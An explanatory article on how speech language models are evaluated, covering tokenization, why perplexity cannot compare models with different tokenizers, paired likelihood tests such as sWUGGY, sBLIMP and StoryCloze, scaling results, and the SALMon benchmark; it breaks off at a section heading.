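# How speech language models are evaluated: likelihood tests, generative measures and trustworthiness tests

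## Speech language models and what can be measured

A speech language model (SLM) is a language model that takes speech as input, produces speech as output, or both. Some SLMs learn to predict the next piece of sound, much as a text language model learns to predict the next piece of text, while others add sound to a model that already handles text. SLMs are meant to keep information that is lost in a transcript. *Salmon* (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024), which introduces one of the main tests of these models, gives the example of "Yeah, I'm sure", which can be sincere or sarcastic depending on the intonation but looks the same in writing. Researchers use the term paralinguistic information for everything speech conveys beyond its words, including emotion, stress, age and accent.

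The older way to build a conversational system is a cascade. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the user's speech into text, a text model composes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades typically excel at tasks that depend on the words and fall behind on tasks that depend on the speaker or the tone. Researchers therefore often run a cascade as a baseline for a speech language model. Some also report a text topline, the score of a text model on the written form of the same test.

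The term "speech language model" has no settled meaning. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for models that both understand and generate speech. Arora and colleagues use it more broadly and sort models by the probability distribution each one learns. Their scheme is more useful for evaluation because the distribution determines what a tester can measure.

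A pure speech model learns p(speech). It predicts sequences of speech tokens, discrete codes that each stand for a short stretch of audio, and uses no text. GSLM, from Facebook AI Research, pioneered this approach. A speech-and-text model learns the joint distribution p(text, speech) and can usually speak. One example is Moshi, a dialogue system that listens and talks at the same time. It starts from a text model and then learns to predict the next speech token and the next text token jointly. A speech-aware text model learns p(text | speech, text). It adds a speech encoder to a finished text model, so that it accepts a recording along with a written instruction and answers in writing. Qwen-Audio-Chat works this way.

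### From recording to tokens and back

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, commonly 16,000 or 24,000 for each second. A language model needs a much shorter sequence, made of items from a finite list. The conversion is easiest to see in GSLM, presented in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022), because it is built from separate parts that can be followed in order.

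First comes an encoder. The best of the encoders they tried for generating speech was HuBERT, a network that learns about speech by filling in masked stretches of audio. It turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a vector of 768 numbers. Next, a clustering algorithm called k-means places a fixed number V of centre points c₁, …, c_V among these vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector x with the index of the nearest centre:

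$$q(x) = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,V\}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2$$

Lakhotia and colleagues tried V = 50, 100 and 200. The recording is now a string of integers, which they call "pseudo-text". They also collapsed repeats, so that 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 became 10 11 21 32 21. This helped the language model but removed the information about how long each sound lasted.

The language model itself is an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind text models. It learned to predict the next integer from the previous ones by training on 6,000 hours of audiobooks. To generate speech, it samples an integer, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Two other networks then turn the integers back into sound. The first converts them to a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and the second converts the spectrogram to a waveform. The team trained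 the first network on recordings of a single reader, so GSLM continues every prompt in her voice, no matter who speaks it.

Tokens like these are called semantic tokens, meaning that they mostly keep the words. Arora and colleagues prefer "phonetic tokens", since the codes resemble speech sounds and do not typically carry meaning. Acoustic tokens come from neural codecs, which engineers design to compress audio and restore it faithfully. These tokens have to keep fine detail, including "speaker identity and background noise" (*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, 2025).

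One code per moment rarely captures that much detail, so many codecs use several lists of codes, or codebooks, in sequence. The first codebook supplies the nearest match to the vector, each later one encodes what the previous matches left over, and the decoder adds the matches together. Mimi, the codec inside Moshi, uses eight codebooks. It also partly combines the two traditions, because its designers trained it to carry some of the phonetic information found in a HuBERT-like encoder.

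The tokenizer paper *TaDiCodec* (2025) distinguishes three rates that describe how densely a tokenizer samples sound. The frame rate is the number of time steps per second. The token rate is the frame rate times the number of tokens in each step. The bitrate is the token rate times the number of bits needed to identify one token, which is 11 for a codebook of 2,048 entries because 2¹¹ = 2,048. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists these figures for several dozen codecs. Two of these codecs appear below, next to the HuBERT tokens that Cuervo and Marxer (2024) used for their experiments in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*.

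| Tokenizer | Frames per second | Codebooks × entries | Tokens per second | Maximum bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT clusters | 25 | 1 × 500 | 25 | 225 |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 × 2,048 | 100 | 1,100 |
| EnCodec, largest setting | 75 | 32 × 1,024 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

The spread is about a hundredfold for the same second of recording. A second of conversation is roughly four text tokens when transcribed.

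A higher bitrate does not necessarily make speech more intelligible, because intelligibility depends on which part of the sound the bits describe. Lakhotia and colleagues rebuilt audio from various tokens and had a recognizer identify the speech sounds. The recognizer got 28% of the sounds wrong with tokens from a plain spectrogram at 215 bits a second, but only 9% wrong with HuBERT tokens at 211 bits a second. They measured bitrate as the entropy of the token sequence divided by its duration, which gives a lower figure than the maximum in the table.

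Some models don't use tokens. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) trained a pure speech model at Apple that starts from noise and refines it into 80 spectrogram frames for each second of speech. Some of the tests below can't be used on this model because it has no codebook and doesn't predict a next token.

### Perplexity, and why it cannot rank these models

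A model that predicts tokens one at a time also assigns a probability to any whole sequence: the product of the probabilities it gave to each token in turn. Such products are astronomically small, so researchers take logarithms and average. For a sequence x of T tokens, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the perplexity (PPL) are

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\big(\mathrm{NLL}(x)\big)$$

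If the logarithms are base 2, the NLL is in bits per token and the perplexity is 2 raised to the NLL. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, other things being equal.

When a tokenizer produces several tokens per frame, an evaluation needs a rule for counting them. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, describe the simple method of putting all the tokens in a single stream and averaging over them. A token that encodes a fine detail of timbre then counts as much as one that determines which word was spoken.

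Perplexity is useful for comparing models that share a tokenizer. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than fifty SLMs of different sizes on the same kind of token and found that the average loss on held-out speech, which is this same NLL, closely tracked the models' scores on tests of grammar and story coherence. Lakhotia and colleagues had already ruled out perplexity for comparing models with different units, since it would depend "in an unknown fashion on their granularity".

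In an invented example, model A uses 25 tokens a second and needs an average of 2 bits to predict each one. Model B uses 12.5 tokens a second and needs an average of 3.5 bits for each.

| | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 25 | 12.5 | |
| Bits per token | 2 | 3.5 | A |
| Perplexity | 2² = 4 | 2³·⁵ ≈ 11.3 | A |
| Bits per second | 50 | 43.75 | B |

Model A has much lower perplexity than model B, but each of B's tokens covers twice as much time and is therefore harder to predict. Over a ten-second recording, A needs 500 bits and B needs 437.5, one-eighth fewer. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders because perplexity is based on total bits divided by the number of tokens, while the second measure divides total bits by the recording's duration.

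Bits per second may still depend on the tokenizer, although it looks fairer than bits per token because a second is the same length under any tokenizer. Text researchers long ago made a similar switch, from bits per token to bits per byte, and it did not fully solve the problem. A fair measure should give the same score to all models that have learned nothing. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers such a model, which spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens. It scores log V bits per token, so the smallest vocabulary gets the best score. Bits per byte is this score multiplied by the number of tokens per byte. On English web text, for a standard family of tokenizers, it is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

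Speech adds a worse problem, because two speech tokenizers keep different parts of the sound, whereas two text tokenizers split the same bytes and the text can be recovered exactly from either. Suppose that A's tokens record the speaker's pitch and B's do not. Model A then needs extra bits to predict the pitch, which might account for the whole gap of 6.25 bits per second between the models. In the extreme case, a tokenizer would give every frame the same code. Any model would then predict the sequence perfectly and get the best possible score on both measures, a perplexity of 1 and zero bits per second, without having learned anything about speech.

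A speech model's loss can improve without a matching gain in ability, even when the tokenizer discards no further information. Cuervo and Marxer merged common runs of HuBERT tokens into longer units, using a vocabulary of 5,000. The merging is reversible, and it shortened their training data from 10.89 billion tokens to 6.31 billion. As computing power increased, the loss of models trained on merged tokens improved at least as fast as that of models trained on the original tokens. Their grammar and story scores improved more slowly, and their scores on the harder story test barely changed. Cuervo and Marxer had expected the shorter sequences to help, and they do not explain why they didn't.

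### Three families of test

The first family of tests, likelihood tests, avoids this problem by comparing probabilities within one model instead of across models. A paired likelihood test gives a model two recordings, a natural one and a version spoiled in some particular respect, and checks which gets the higher probability. In sWUGGY, the pair might be the word "brick" and the non-word "blick". The score is the share of pairs in which the natural recording gets the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Because both recordings pass through the same tokenizer and the same model, the score does not depend on the unit of measurement. These tests are fast and cheap, since nobody has to generate audio or listen to it.

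Likelihood tests require a model that can assign a probability to a recording. Pure speech models and speech-and-text models usually can. A speech-aware text model assigns probabilities only to text, so the tests do not apply to it. They are also unsuitable for the Apple model, because calculating an exact likelihood would take too much computation. Ramapuram and colleagues instead counted how often short runs of speech sounds occur in the model's output and measured how much those frequencies differ from the ones in real speech.

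A more basic limit of likelihood tests is that a model can prefer "brick" to "blick" every time and still be unable to produce a sensible sentence. The second family, generative measures, judges a model's output by whether it continues a prompt sensibly, answers a question correctly or follows an instruction. All three kinds of SLM can take these tests, but the output is harder to score. Researchers use three main scoring methods.

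One approach is to transcribe the speech with automatic speech recognition (ASR), so that any method for scoring text can be used. A tester can compare a spoken answer with the correct one, or compute generative perplexity, which is the perplexity a text model assigns to the transcript. Generative perplexity avoids the problem with models A and B because the same text model and tokenizer score every model's output, but the recognizer's mistakes affect the result. Ramapuram and colleagues chose not to use it for their own model. They argued that current pure speech models have the linguistic skill of a three- or four-year-old, and that recognizers transcribe such speech too inconsistently for the score to be very informative.

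The oldest method is to have a panel of listeners rate audio. Their average rating, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, is the mean opinion score (MOS). The highest score achievable in practice varies. When Lakhotia and colleagues asked listeners to rate the intelligibility of speech samples, unaltered human recordings scored 4.83 in one collection and 4.30 in another. A model's score of 4.0 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same listeners rated real speech.

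Human listeners are slow and expensive, so some evaluations instead use a model judge, which is a text, audio or embedding model that scores the output. Hsu and colleagues used embedding models, which convert recordings to vectors so that similar recordings end up close together. Their judge passes a continuation if it is closer to the natural ending of a recording than to a spoiled one. Because a judge that cannot tell good endings from bad ones cannot grade reliably, they first tested each candidate judge on pairs with a known answer, using human accuracy on the same pairs as the threshold.

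The third family, the trustworthiness tests, covers whether people can rely on a model and whether it can do harm. Testers check whether the model reports sounds that are not in the recording, such as a barking dog, whether its answers change with the speaker's apparent age or sex, and whether it will produce abusive speech or imitate a real person's voice. The instruments are largely the same as for the generative measures, but here the tester looks for failures. A model can do well on every question-answering test and still fail the trustworthiness tests badly.

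Other authors group the measures differently. Lakhotia and colleagues used a two-by-two grid, with sound or language on one axis and encoding or generating on the other. Maimon and colleagues list modelling, generative and task measures, but not trustworthiness. Their modelling measures are the likelihood tests under another name, and their task measures cover jobs such as recognizing speech or emotion on request. The first version of the survey by Arora and colleagues, from April 2025, had three groups: likelihood, generative and trustworthiness. It put question answering and similar tasks under generative. The October 2025 version added a fourth group, interactivity, which covers how quickly a model replies, whether it takes its turn at the right moment and what it does when someone interrupts. The addition reflects how much work on live conversation had appeared between the two versions.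 Interactivity still belongs with the generative measures, because a model's output includes when it speaks as well as what it says.

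## Word, grammar and story pairs: sWUGGY, sBLIMP and StoryCloze

The most widely used paired likelihood tests are sWUGGY, which pairs real words with invented ones; sBLIMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones; and two spoken versions of StoryCloze, which pair right and wrong endings of a short story. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020) introduced sWUGGY and sBLIMP in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* for models that learn from raw audio alone. They needed a substitute for perplexity and wanted simple tasks on which people and models could be compared directly.

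### How the pairs are built

The nonwords in sWUGGY come from Wuggy, a program that takes a real word and lists invented ones with similar syllables and sound sequences that the language allows. It might turn "brick" into "blick" and "squalled" into "squilled". The pairs also had to work with a speech synthesizer, so Nguyen and colleagues converted each item's phonetic transcription into spelling and back, and kept a pair only if both transcriptions were unchanged.

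A model could still do well without knowing any words if the real words simply contained commoner sounds. To prevent this, the team scored every item by how frequent its phonemes (speech sounds) are, and by how frequent its pairs of neighbouring phonemes are. For a list L of word and nonword pairs, let acc_m(L) be the share of pairs in which the real word has the higher score of type m. The aim was to bring this quantity close to zero:

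$$\text{imbalance}(L) = \sum_{m} \left|\,\mathrm{acc}_m(L) - 0.5\,\right|$$

They built the list one word at a time, drawing a candidate nonword at random and rejecting it if it increased the imbalance. The first list was very near 50% overall, but the real word still had an advantage when it was short or common, so they repeated the balancing within groups of words of similar length and frequency.

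The main test set has 20,000 pairs whose real words all occur in LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobooks used to train many speech models. Researchers call these words "in-vocabulary". Another 20,000 pairs use real words that don't occur in LibriSpeech. Four synthetic voices, two male and two female, read every test item.

sBLIMP adapts BLiMP, a written test whose sentence pairs come from hand-written grammar templates. One pair is "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". Another ends "the boy can't help himself" or "the boy can't help herself". Nguyen and colleagues dropped five of the 68 templates and altered nine more so that the sentences would have suitable intonation. They also removed homophones, compound words and anything absent from LibriSpeech. The test set has 63,000 pairs, shared out among the same four voices. Balancing worked less well here than for single words. On the development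 set, a model that knows only how common each word is scores 54.4% overall, and 75% in one of the twelve areas of grammar.

The newer story tests come from *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023), which used a single synthetic voice to read StoryCloze, a written test of common sense. Each item is a four-sentence everyday story with two possible fifth sentences, one true and one false. In an invented example, Tom burns the dinner just before his guests arrive, and the true ending is that he orders pizza. Spoken StoryCloze keeps the written test's false ending, which is fluent and plausible on the surface. Perhaps Tom proudly serves the meal. Topic StoryCloze takes its false ending from another story, so Tom might win a horse race. The model scores the two complete five-sentence recordings.

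People get 79.9% on the Spoken version and 90.2% on the Topic version. These figures probably understate human ability, because ties counted as mistakes. Listeners rated how natural each recording was from 1 to 5, and were marked correct only if they rated the true ending higher. They would probably do better if they had to choose one of the two endings.

### Scoring one pair by hand

Suppose a tokenizer turns a recording of "brick" into 6 tokens and a recording of "blick" into 8, and a model gives "brick" a total log-probability of −12 and "blick" −14.4, in natural logarithms.

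| | "brick" | "blick" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 | 8 | |
| Total log-probability | −12 | −14.4 | "brick" |
| Average per token | −12 / 6 = −2.0 | −14.4 / 8 = −1.8 | "blick" |

The model passes when scored by the total, which makes the recording of "brick" e²·⁴, or about 11, times as probable as the recording of "blick". The same model fails on the same recordings when scored by the average.

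Neither rule is obviously right. The total penalizes longer sequences because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a word can score lower merely because the synthesizer drew out a vowel. The average removes that penalty but can favor longer sequences instead, because the later tokens of a long, steady sound are easy to predict and raise the average without bearing on whether the word exists.

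Researchers have used both the total and the average. Hassid and colleagues averaged over tokens. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used the total for the smaller baseline models. The larger ones were BERT models, which fill in hidden tokens from the context on both sides and so have no left-to-right probability to add up. For those, they hid a run of tokens, recorded the probability of the hidden run, moved along a few tokens and repeated. One model's sWUGGY score ranged from 59% to 73% across the run lengths and step sizes they tried.

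That spread is larger than most of the differences between models that papers report as progress. So although a paired score does not depend on the tokenizer's unit of measurement, as the first section explained, it still depends on how the token log-probabilities are added up.

### From the 2020 baselines to GSLM2

The best speech baseline of 2020 had the same general design as GSLM, with an encoder, 50 clusters and a language model trained on LibriSpeech. It scored 75.5% on the in-vocabulary words of sWUGGY and 56.2% on sBLIMP. A text topline trained on phonetic transcriptions of the same audiobooks scored 97.7% and 66.9%. RoBERTa, a text model trained on about 3,000 times as much text, scored 82.1% on sBLIMP.

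With correct phoneme labels, 960 hours of audiobooks are enough for a model to learn which words exist, so the speech baseline's low sWUGGY score came mainly from its tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a topline on correct labels repeated for every frame, as speech tokens are. It scored 91.9% on sWUGGY, about six points below the topline without repeats. On sBLIMP, which tests grammar, even the topline without repeats scored only 66.9%, and getting much further took far more data. On the sBLIMP development set, the speech baseline scored 74.8% on ellipsis but only 51.6% on subject-verb agreement, the kind of error in "dogs eats meat".

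The historical sWUGGY score of 75.5% for the BERT speech baseline is in some doubt. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) lists it as 68%, while the baseline's sBLIMP score and the text toplines are unchanged. The challenge drew eight systems from four groups, all with small computing budgets, and the best sWUGGY score was 65%.

By November 2026 a pure speech model could do considerably better. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to GSLM from Meta. Its encoder produces six tokens for each moment, one from each of six layers, because some layers keep more phonetic detail and others keep more of the regularities of words and topics. The largest version has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 6 million hours of English conversation. Higuchi and colleagues also trained text models of matching size on transcripts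 of the same recordings, as toplines.

| Model | Language model trained on | sWUGGY words | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech baseline, 2020 | 960 hours | in-vocabulary | 75.5 | 56.2 | – | – |
| Phone-based text topline, 2020 | transcripts of the same hours | in-vocabulary | 97.7 | 66.9 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB of text | in-vocabulary | 96.3 | 82.1 | – | – |
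| TWIST-13B, 2023 | text, then 150,000 hours | in-vocabulary | 84.1 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 55.4 |
| The same model | | all | 74.5 | | | |
| GSLM2, 1.2B | 60,000 hours | all | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |
| Its text topline | transcripts of the same hours | all | 83.8 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 |
| GSLM2, 6.5B | 6 million hours | all | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |
| People | | – | – | 88.6 (written BLiMP) | 90.2 | 79.9 |

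Scores depend heavily on the word set, which the table lists in its own column. TWIST-13B, the largest model from Hassid and colleagues, is a text model retrained on speech tokens. It scores 84.1% on in-vocabulary words and 74.5% on all words. Since the full set is half in-vocabulary and half out-of-vocabulary, its accuracy on the out-of-vocabulary half must be about 65%. The real gain between 2020 and 2026 is almost certainly larger than the five points in the table (75.5% to 80.7%), because the later figure is for the harder set. "Out-of-vocabulary" also means only that a word is absent from LibriSpeech. A training set with 6 million hours of conversation presumably contains many of those words.

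On Topic StoryCloze, GSLM2 matches the human raters. Their scores, 90.5% and 90.2%, are indistinguishable because with 1,871 stories, the sampling error for a score near 90% is roughly ±1.4 points. On Spoken StoryCloze, GSLM2 is still almost 17 points behind the raters. The text topline for the 60,000-hour model scores lower than GSLM2 there and not much better than guessing, so the obstacle at that scale can't be the use of speech instead of text. Audiobooks may be an inefficient way to teach this kind of common sense, whether as speech or as text.

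There is a catch in how GSLM2 earns its scores. The model has two ways of assigning probabilities. The part that generates its speech predicts all six tokens at every step, including the many that simply repeat the previous one. A separate set of outputs predicts each stream on its own, and Higuchi and colleagues score these only at the points where a token changes. They use the second method for all the paired tests. For a 300-million-parameter version trained on 6,000 hours, they report both:

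| Scoring method | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate streams, changes only | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Generating part, every step | 66.7 | 56.3 | 61.7 |

They argue that the repeats dilute the score with information about how long each sound lasts, which has little to do with words or grammar. This is reasonable, and the earlier models they compare against also drop repeats. But only the second row corresponds to the probability of the whole token sequence, and its scores are 10 to 17 points lower. The published scores are therefore evidence that the network contains the information needed to separate the pairs, but not that the part that generates speech uses it equally well.

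Higuchi and colleagues also chose which layers to use by averaging development-set scores on sWUGGY, sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze. This is normal practice, but it tunes the design to these three tests specifically.

### How much more speech a model needs

Cuervo and Marxer used the grammar and story tests to estimate how fast speech models improve compared with text models. They fitted a power law to the best score Q achieved with a given amount of computation C:

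$$Q \propto C^{\gamma}$$

A larger exponent γ means faster improvement. If a text model needs k times as much computation to raise Q by some factor, a speech model needs k^(γ_text/γ_speech) times as much to raise Q by the same factor. The last column below gives this multiplier for k = 10.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Speech equivalent of 10 times the computation for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
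| sBLIMP | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | about 1,400 times |
| Topic StoryCloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | about 36 times |
| Spoken StoryCloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | about 500 times |

This is the basis of their much-quoted finding that the linguistic ability of speech models grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than that of text models. They consider extrapolations from it optimistic because the power laws don't account for scores flattening as they approach their ceiling. The text models in the comparison had also probably trained for longer than was efficient, which made them look worse than they should.

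The kind of training material matters as well as the amount. Cuervo and Marxer suspected that audiobooks are poor material for learning how a story holds together, because a plot runs over many pages and their models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once. They used a speech synthesizer to read 72,000 hours of very short, simple stories. Models trained on these stories beat models trained on an equal amount of audiobook speech in both story tests, at every model size. Because the same synthetic voice reads the test, they recorded the test again with other voices, and the advantage remained. A good StoryCloze score can therefore come partly from training on short stories.

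GSLM2 bears directly on the pessimistic estimate. Higuchi and colleagues fitted a similar law to the errors their models still made, using the hours of training data N in place of computation:

$$\text{error} = a\,N^{-\gamma}$$

The exponent γ, averaged over sWUGGY, sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze, was 0.040 for a model using the older tokens, 0.060 for GSLM2 and 0.073 for text. At these values, ten times as much data removes about 9% of the remaining errors with the older tokens, 13% with GSLM2 and 15% with text. Most of the improvement in the exponent came from better tokens. Using six streams at once lowered the error by roughly the same proportion at every scale.

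At 6 million hours, the model with the older tokens would need an estimated 10,000 times as much additional data to match the text topline, and GSLM2 would need about 100 times as much. The fitted curves imply that this gap widens as the data grows. If the exponents hold, the speech needed to match a text model grows as the text model's data raised to the power 0.073/0.060, or about 1.2. Each tenfold increase in text data would then make the ratio of speech to text about 1.6 times larger. This projection is rough because the fit uses five training sizes.

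Recording quality also matters. When Higuchi and colleagues trained GSLM2 on 6,000 hours of European Parliament speeches, recorded with varied microphones and in varied rooms, it scored 11.4 points below its text topline on sWUGGY. The gap was only 3.2 points with the same amount of audiobook speech. The gap on Topic StoryCloze hardly changed. This may be because noise blurs individual sounds, which would make "brick" hard to tell from "blick" but leave enough words clear to identify a story's topic.

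### Accidental clues and harder pairs

On sBLIMP, the 1.2-billion-parameter GSLM2 scores 71.8%, slightly above the 71.5% of its text topline, a text model trained on the same words. A speech model should not normally learn grammar better than such a text model, so Higuchi and colleagues looked for another explanation. They built a cascade in which Whisper, a speech recognizer, transcribed the test recordings and the text topline scored the transcripts. This table is for models trained on 6,000 hours.

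| | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text topline on the original text | 79.5 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
| Text topline on Whisper's transcripts | 70.6 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| GSLM2 on the recordings | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 |

Transcription should only lose information, so scores should fall, and on two of the tests they did. Whisper tends to turn a nonword into a real word, which removes the contrast that sWUGGY relies on. In the story test, it sometimes transcribed the same four opening sentences differently for the two endings. But sBLIMP scores rose by four points, partly because the synthesizer had read words written in capitals, such as "WHO", letter by letter in some ungrammatical sentences. A model can use this odd pronunciation to pick out the wrong sentence without knowing any grammar, so every sBLIMP score since 2020 may be somewhat inflated.

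Some grammatical contrasts can't be heard, such as the one between the French verb forms "aurais" and "aurait", which sound the same. To make a French and a German sBLIMP, Higuchi and colleagues used a text model to find such pairs, then removed them, and native speakers checked a sample. With models trained on 6,000 hours of parliamentary speech, the text toplines scored 95.0% in French and 88.9% in German, while GSLM2 scored 69.4% and 72.3%. The grammar gap in these languages is much larger than one would expect from the English test.

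Strong text models now score so close to the maximum on written paired tests that the tests no longer separate them. Pythia, an open text model that Cuervo and Marxer used as a topline, already got 97.5% on the written Topic StoryCloze. Speech is heading the same way, since the commercial speech models that Higuchi and colleagues tried all exceeded 98% on both story tests. These models don't expose their probabilities, so they have to answer "A" or "B" instead.

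LongTail-Swap is a harder replacement. It began as a written test, and Higuchi and colleagues made a spoken version. Each item has two correct sentences and two faulty ones made by swapping a word between them. For example, swapping "cat" and "boat" in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" gives "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model that only finds "cat" more probable than "boat" gets the first comparison right and the second wrong, so it scores 50%. The design cancels out such preferences, whereas sWUGGY and sBLIMP need elaborate balancing to do so.

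The test has three parts, and each part's score is an average over groups of words ranging from very rare to very common. The results below are for models trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks or their transcripts.

| Part | What the exchange breaks | GSLM2 | Text topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | Meaning: "The boat is sleeping on the mat" | 79.5 | 87.3 |
| InflectionSwap | Word form: "He couldn't sleeping last night" | 78.5 | 94.2 |
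| AgreementSwap | Agreement: "The strategists analyzes" | 69.9 | 85.4 |

The same two models score about equally on sBLIMP but differ by more than 15 points on LongTail-Swap's inflection and agreement tasks. Rare words don't explain the gap, because the text topline stays well ahead even on common ones. LongTail-Swap is probably the better guide to how well these models handle word endings, because sBLIMP mixes many kinds of grammar and its spelled-out words give clues that LongTail-Swap seems largely to avoid. LongTail-Swap may exaggerate the gap a little, because a text model wrote the sentences and the filter kept only items that a text model could reliably solve. It also can't track progress as training data grows, because its word groups depend on that data and so the items change each time.

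Pairs can also differ in their pauses rather than their words. ProsAudit, which Maureen de Seyssel and colleagues published in 2023, compares recordings with pauses in natural places, such as between two words, to recordings with pauses in unnatural places, such as the middle of a word.

### One recording or the word itself

All these tests assume that the probability of a recording can stand in for the probability of the word or sentence in it. Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*. There are countless possible recordings of "brick", which differ in voice, speed, mood and room, and a speech model gives each one its own probability. sWUGGY compares particular recordings of "brick" with particular recordings of "blick". A model that has learned the word can still fail the pair if it gives a low probability to the way "brick" is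 pronounced in one recording.

The probability of the word itself is the sum over all the recordings that a listener would hear as that word. Nobody can list them all, so Hopton and colleagues estimate the sum by importance sampling. They have a speech synthesizer say the word many times, and they weight each result to correct for how often the synthesizer produces it. In slightly simplified form:

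$$p(\text{word}) = \sum_{r\,\in\,R} p(r) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{r_n \in R\}\,\frac{p(r_n)}{q(r_n)}$$

Here R is the set of recordings that a speech recognizer transcribes as the word, p(r) is the speech model's probability for a recording, q(r) is the synthesizer's, and r₁ to r_N are the synthesized samples. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the recognizer transcribes the sample as the right word and 0 otherwise.

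A toy case shows why the weights are needed. Suppose that there are only three ways to say "brick".

| Pronunciation | Speech model, p | Synthesizer, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

The true sum of p is 0.010. Over many samples, the average weight approaches 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.050, which is also 0.010. The synthesizer rarely produces the third pronunciation, but that pronunciation has a larger weight each time it appears. If the test happens to use the first pronunciation, and its recording of "blick" has a probability of 0.002, the model fails the pair. But if the probabilities of all the ways of saying "blick" add up to only 0.004, the model should have passed.

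Hopton and colleagues used whole sentences to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it in four speech language models, including the original GSLM. They generated 500 spoken versions of each sentence in a wide range of voices. For each word, they divided the estimated probability of the sentence up to and including that word by the estimated probability of the part before it.

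They used existing measurements of pupil size to test which kind of probability matters to people. Pupils widen with mental effort, and a long-standing theory holds that less predictable words take more effort to process. The measurements came from 21 people with normal hearing who listened to 162 sentences. Some sentences had predictable endings, such as "The doctor prescribes the drug", and others did not, such as "Bill might discuss the foam". With all four models, the estimated probability of the word predicted pupil size better than the probability of the particular recording did. With only one of the four, the recording's probability, taken word by word, predicted pupil size significantly better than using no probability.

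This supports the claim that the two quantities differ and that the one for the word is closer to what listeners respond to, but the effect is weak. When Hopton and colleagues controlled for each measurement's position in the sentence, no version of the probability improved the predictions, including one from a text model. All the sentences came from a single speaker reading in a flat tone, so the study provides little evidence about expressive speech. They also did not rescore sWUGGY or sBLIMP with their method, and nobody has shown that doing so would change the ranking of speech models.

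The problem is probably worse for some models than for others. If the quirks of individual recordings are random, over thousands of pairs they mostly push scores towards 50%. This effect should be stronger for models whose tokens keep more detail about the voice and the room, so a model with acoustic tokens may score lower than one with semantic tokens even if it has learned just as many words. Quirks that consistently affect the same side of the pair, like the spelled-out "WHO", are more harmful because they can raise a score as well as lower it.

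The remedy would be hard to apply to sWUGGY. At 500 samples per item, the 20,000 in-vocabulary pairs alone would require 20 million recordings. The method also relies on a recognizer to confirm that each sample is the intended word, and one that turns nonwords into real words would reject many good samples of "blick". A precaution that needs fewer recordings is to use several voices for each item. sWUGGY uses four, and Higuchi and colleagues used six for their French and German tests and averaged the accuracy. This keeps the result from depending on a single voice, though it doesn't give the probability of the word.

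## Voice, mood and background sound: SALMon

sWUGGY, sBLIMP and StoryCloze change the words, so a model could do well on them without registering who is speaking, in what mood or where. SALMon, from Maimon and colleagues, keeps the words of each pair the same and changes the sound. It has two levels. In the consistency tasks, something about the spoiled recording changes partway through, such as the speaker or the background noise. In the alignment tasks nothing changes midway, but the sound of the spoiled recording doesn't suit the words.

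As in the other paired tests, the score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the natural recording, except that a tie earns half a point:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}D}{n}$$

n is the number of pairs, W is the number of pairs in which the natural recording has the higher likelihood M, and D is the number of ties. M is an average over the recording's tokens.

As printed, the paper's formula for M averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. Averaging logarithms penalizes a single very improbable token far more heavily. The formula probably contains a notation error, because Hsu and colleagues scored the smallest TWIST model with average logarithms and got exactly the published result on all six consistency tasks.

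### How the pairs are made

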